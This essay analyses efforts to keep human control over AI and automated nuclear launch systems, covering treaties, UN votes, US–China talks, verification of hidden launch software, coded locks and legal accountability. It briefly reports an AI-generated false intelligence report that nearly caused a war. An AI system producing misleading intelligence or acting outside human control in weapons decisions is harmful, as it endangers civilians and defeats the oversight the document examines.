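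A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had passed neither when *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) described them that November.

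For weapons in general, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", the same circumstances that make automation tempting.

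About sixty countries have endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI. Its first version, from February 2023, included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that countries began endorsing that November omits it.

Horowitz lists China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as having said that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not address whether he may make it in advance. In January 2022, however, Russia joined the other four in a statement (Russian text in TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны*) in which each said it would maintain and strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended nuclear use. A machine firing by mistake would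 clearly be unintended use, but the five governments left the choice of measures to themselves.

### Votes and talks since 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution proposed by Mexico on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

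Three governments that had promised human control in 2022 voted against a resolution demanding it in 2025. The resolution's wording may explain why. Its demand covers whole command systems, including the automatic transmission of orders, whereas the three had promised control only over "critical" actions. It also opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use, which governments that rely on deterrence are unlikely to welcome.

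Even a unanimous vote would not have obliged states to do anything, because General Assembly resolutions are generally not legally binding. Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution is valuable because it gives states a place to keep discussing the subject.

The 2026 NPT review conference, which might have endorsed a common promise, ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In November a UN committee passed Russia's resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The drafters had expressly excluded military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

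Negotiators have got further on conventional weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. These fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Before its review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats told The News International that Russian objections over procedure had already forced several meetings to be cancelled (*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

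On 21 November, the conference settled for two more years of work on an "instrument" whose legal status remains open. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiating such an instrument. The major military powers can be outvoted in the Assembly, but its votes don't bind them. The convention can produce binding rules, but any one member can block them, and it covers only conventional weapons, which excludes nuclear launch systems.

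The United States and China have returned to the subject in bilateral talks. In their accounts of the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, the Chinese government wrote that "AI must be kept under human control", and the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange practices for ["keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology"].

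Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) carried his remarks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", which would include firing a ship's gun at a missile. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, so there is no text to settle which he meant. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure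 could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day promising to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no date and did not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The table shows how the wording of each promise applies to two machines. One retaliates according to a fixed rule, and nobody can stop it. The other uses AI to assess an alarm, and a president with two minutes left approves its recommendation.

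| Text | Does it rule out the fixed launch rule? | Does it rule out the hurried approval? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power working paper, 2022 | Probably | Perhaps, if the AI's assessment leaves people too little involvement | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes, unless switching the machine on counts as the decision | No | Political promise |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Not if the rule doesn't use AI | Probably not | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
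| UN resolution, 2025 | Probably | Perhaps, depending on what "oversight" means | Not binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Yes, unless switching it on counts as involvement | No | Spoken account only |

### Checking for people, and for code

An inspector can count the officers at a command post, watch them change shifts and ask them to respond to a simulated alarm. These checks show that people are present and know what to do, but not that a launch requires them, because a program could send the launch signal along another cable.

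Suppose a state has promised to staff all twenty of its command posts but has secretly emptied two. Inspectors who visit five at random have a 45% chance of finding at least one empty post. Now suppose all twenty are staffed, but two contain a hidden launch program, which an inspector visiting either post would find one time in twenty. Inspectors who visit five posts now have only about a 2.5% chance of finding the program.

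A physical barrier that software cannot bypass is easier to check. If a state keeps its warheads in a separate building from its missiles, inspectors could confirm this without reading any code. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. Separate storage has a serious drawback, since an enemy might destroy the building before anyone had loaded the missiles, and it doesn't work for submarines already at sea.

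A state could design its launch circuit so that an officer has to insert a plug to complete it. Inspectors could test that the circuit was dead without the plug, then seal the cabinet and return unannounced to check it. The state could still build a second circuit elsewhere, but it would have to hide hardware as well as software.

States can also hold fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent checks of whether their nuclear weapons and supporting systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that every nuclear-armed state now needs a review that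 covers AI. Past reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgement was central. Williams thinks reviewers can no longer rely on any of these assumptions. AI may already affect a nuclear decision through intelligence analysis or cyber operations, before anyone connects it to a launch system.

A useful review would trace a false alarm through the whole system. For the June 1980 false alarm, for example, reviewers could have deliberately fed the faulty missile counts into NORAD's messages and recorded who noticed and what other information they had. For a system that uses AI, reviewers could also ask what an officer would still know if the software were wrong.

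Such a review can work without proving anything to a rival, because a government that finds a dangerous fault in its own warning system benefits from fixing it even if no other country does the same. The government therefore has much less temptation to cheat than it would with a pledge.

### Telling the other side about an accident

When one government warns another about a rocket launch, the warning helps only if it reaches the radar crews. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews, and officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

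The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. War on the Rocks treats the new American and Chinese channel as a similar measure. The channel is voluntary and has no verification or enforcement, but it might keep a mistake from becoming a war. According to the article, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran.

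The United States and China have to decide what to report before their planned AI incident channel can work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would likely trigger a report. Both governments would first need laws requiring AI companies to tell them about such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

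Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military systems. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, among other things, and set up regular meetings where naval officers could review incidents. Horowitz's version would give states a forum to share information about where and how they deploy systems that use machine learning. The United States and China could start from the talks they already hold on maritime incidents.

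The comparison is imperfect because both navies could see a ship point its guns. If an uncrewed boat rams a destroyer, both sides see the collision, but only the boat's owner knows whether someone ordered it. The owner could blame the software for a deliberate attack, or refuse to admit a real fault for fear of revealing a weakness. Regular meetings would help somewhat, since an excuse becomes less believable when it is repeated.

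None of these channels can stop an automated retaliation system that has no override, because the people who answer the telephone will have no way to call off the strike.

### Locks that hold a weapon back

Technology can also bind a state to restraint. A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. In outline, it works like this:

1. While the weapon is in storage or on alert, the lock blocks the signal that would arm it. The people guarding the weapon don't have the code.
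2. If the president orders its use, a higher headquarters sends the code to the crew.
3. The crew check that the order is genuine and enter the code.
4. If the code is correct, the lock lets the arming signal through. On later designs, too many wrong attempts disable the weapon.
5. The weapon still won't explode until its sensors detect the conditions of a real flight or drop, such as the right acceleration.

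President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Members of Congress had visited bases there and found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, with little more than one American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off.

The two-person rule protects nuclear weapons from misuse by their own crews. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its launch codes, and each of the two people present must know enough to spot a wrong action by the other. In an American missile launch centre, the safe that holds the codes has two locks, and the key switches are too far apart for one person to reach both at once.

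Requiring two officers to launch instead of one makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes a genuine order more likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one officer in 1,000 would try to launch without orders in a given year, and that 5% of officers would fail to carry out a genuine order. If the two officers act independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, while the chance that a genuine order fails rises from 5% to almost 10%.

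Designers can recover the lost readiness with spare crews. In a squadron with five two-officer crews, where any two crews can launch, a genuine order fails about once in 2,400 times, while an unauthorised launch needs four willing officers. This calculation assumes that the crews act independently, but a convincing forged order would fool them all in the same way.

The political scientist Peter Feaver called this conflict the "always/never dilemma", because leaders want weapons that always work when they give the order and never work otherwise. Commanders have often cared more about "always". Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. British missile submarines have no lock that needs a code from outside, so their commanders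 can act on a prime minister's letter after the government has been destroyed.

A coded lock stops any person or program that lacks the code. It does nothing to keep people in control if a launch computer stores the code. If only the president and a few officials know it, no machine can launch without them, but an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing them. Restricting the code this tightly therefore creates the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

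Splitting the code can ease this problem. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret among several people so that any group of a chosen size can reconstruct it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose seven officials in different places each hold a share, and any three of them, but no fewer, can unlock the weapons. If each official has a 50% chance of surviving an attack, there is a 77% chance that at least three survive, compared with 50% for a single code holder. The arrangement would be too slow for a launch on warning, but it could suit submarines and other forces that can wait.

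A lock on a nuclear warhead, unlike a pledge, keeps working in a crisis. The country that owns the warheads could remove the locks, but replacing them in hundreds of warheads would take far longer than most crises last.

### Who may decide in advance

A leader who switches on an automatic launch system makes the launch decision for whoever is in office when an attack comes. In the United States, a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders, and in Britain officials destroy the former prime minister's letters of instruction to nuclear submarine commanders. A system that nobody could switch off would take this freedom away from later leaders without any election having authorised it.

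Promises of restraint have the opposite weakness, because a successor can drop them too easily. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China, but that they did not seem particularly interested. The administration took up the dialogue over a year later, when a powerful new AI model alarmed both governments. A statute is harder to undo because Congress must vote to repeal it. A president might still argue that a law limiting how he commands nuclear forces is unconstitutional, and no court has settled the question.

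If the machine fires, the state that owns it is responsible under international law, just as it would be if its president had ordered the launch. Holding an individual responsible is harder. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused acted with intent and knowledge. A leader who approved a rule to destroy cities after an attack might meet that test if the machine worked as planned, because she knew what it would do. If it fired because of a faulty sensor, she did not intend the launch, and neither did the engineers or the officer who was too slow to use the override. The law is therefore weakest for accidental launches, which careful design could do most to prevent.

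The political obstacles are also growing. In their declaration of 19 November, published in full in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), Trump, Xi and Putin called respect for the immunity of state officials paramount and said that the court must not abuse its jurisdiction. A state could close part of the gap at home by requiring a named official to approve each automatic system and answer for what it does. That official would have to judge beforehand whether each possible launch would be legal, because a machine, unlike an officer, can't refuse an illegal order.

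Whether a legislature must consent depends partly on what the machine does. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, though presidents have long claimed the authority to repel a sudden attack without its approval. A machine that retaliates only after nuclear explosions on American soil could fall under that authority. A machine that launched when an enemy crossed a border abroad would start a war without Congress having chosen the opponent or the date.

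Building an automated launch system takes years, so the usual objection to consulting Congress about nuclear use, that there is no time, doesn't apply. Secrecy is a better objection, since a public debate could reveal which sensors an enemy should attack. But a government has to reveal what would trigger the system anyway if it wants the system to deter anyone.

### The case against a total ban

A ban on automated retaliation could lead states to choose more dangerous alternatives. A state that fears a disarming strike, the kind Horowitz expects to be most tempted to automate, might launch on warning or let junior officers fire without asking their superiors. If launching on warning carried a 0.5% yearly chance of a mistaken launch and a machine that waited for explosions carried 0.1%, replacing the machine with launching on warning could make accidental war five times as likely.

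Submarines, mobile launchers and scattered command posts would address the same fear without handing the decision to a machine, but North Korea or Pakistan might not be able to afford enough of them. A ban could still allow the automatic transmission of orders, so a state could build a system like Perimeter as long as officers made the final decision. Such a system would help orders get through, but it would not remove the doubt about whether the officers would give them.

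A ban on all AI in nuclear command would also give up possible benefits. Agahi suggests that software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or notice from unusual readings that a sensor is broken. She also warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and points to the American and Israeli war against Iran, in which American forces used AI to help identify targets. A strike on a school in Minab in February 2026 killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The benefits and the danger both concern warning and advice, which is a reason to regulate those functions separately from launch.

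A ban would make automatic threats harder to use even if inspectors never found a single program. Opponents can also object that nobody could verify a ban, so honest states would comply and dishonest ones would cheat. But cheating would largely defeat the purpose of a machine meant to frighten an enemy, because its owner would have to hide it from inspectors and allies while convincing the enemy that it existed. Any announcement would be an admission that the owner had broken the ban.

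This reply fails for a machine meant only to ensure retaliation. A state can value such a machine even while keeping it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. A ban would do least to stop a government that feared losing its leaders and was willing to keep the system secret. That government would probably respond more to forces and communications that could survive an attack.
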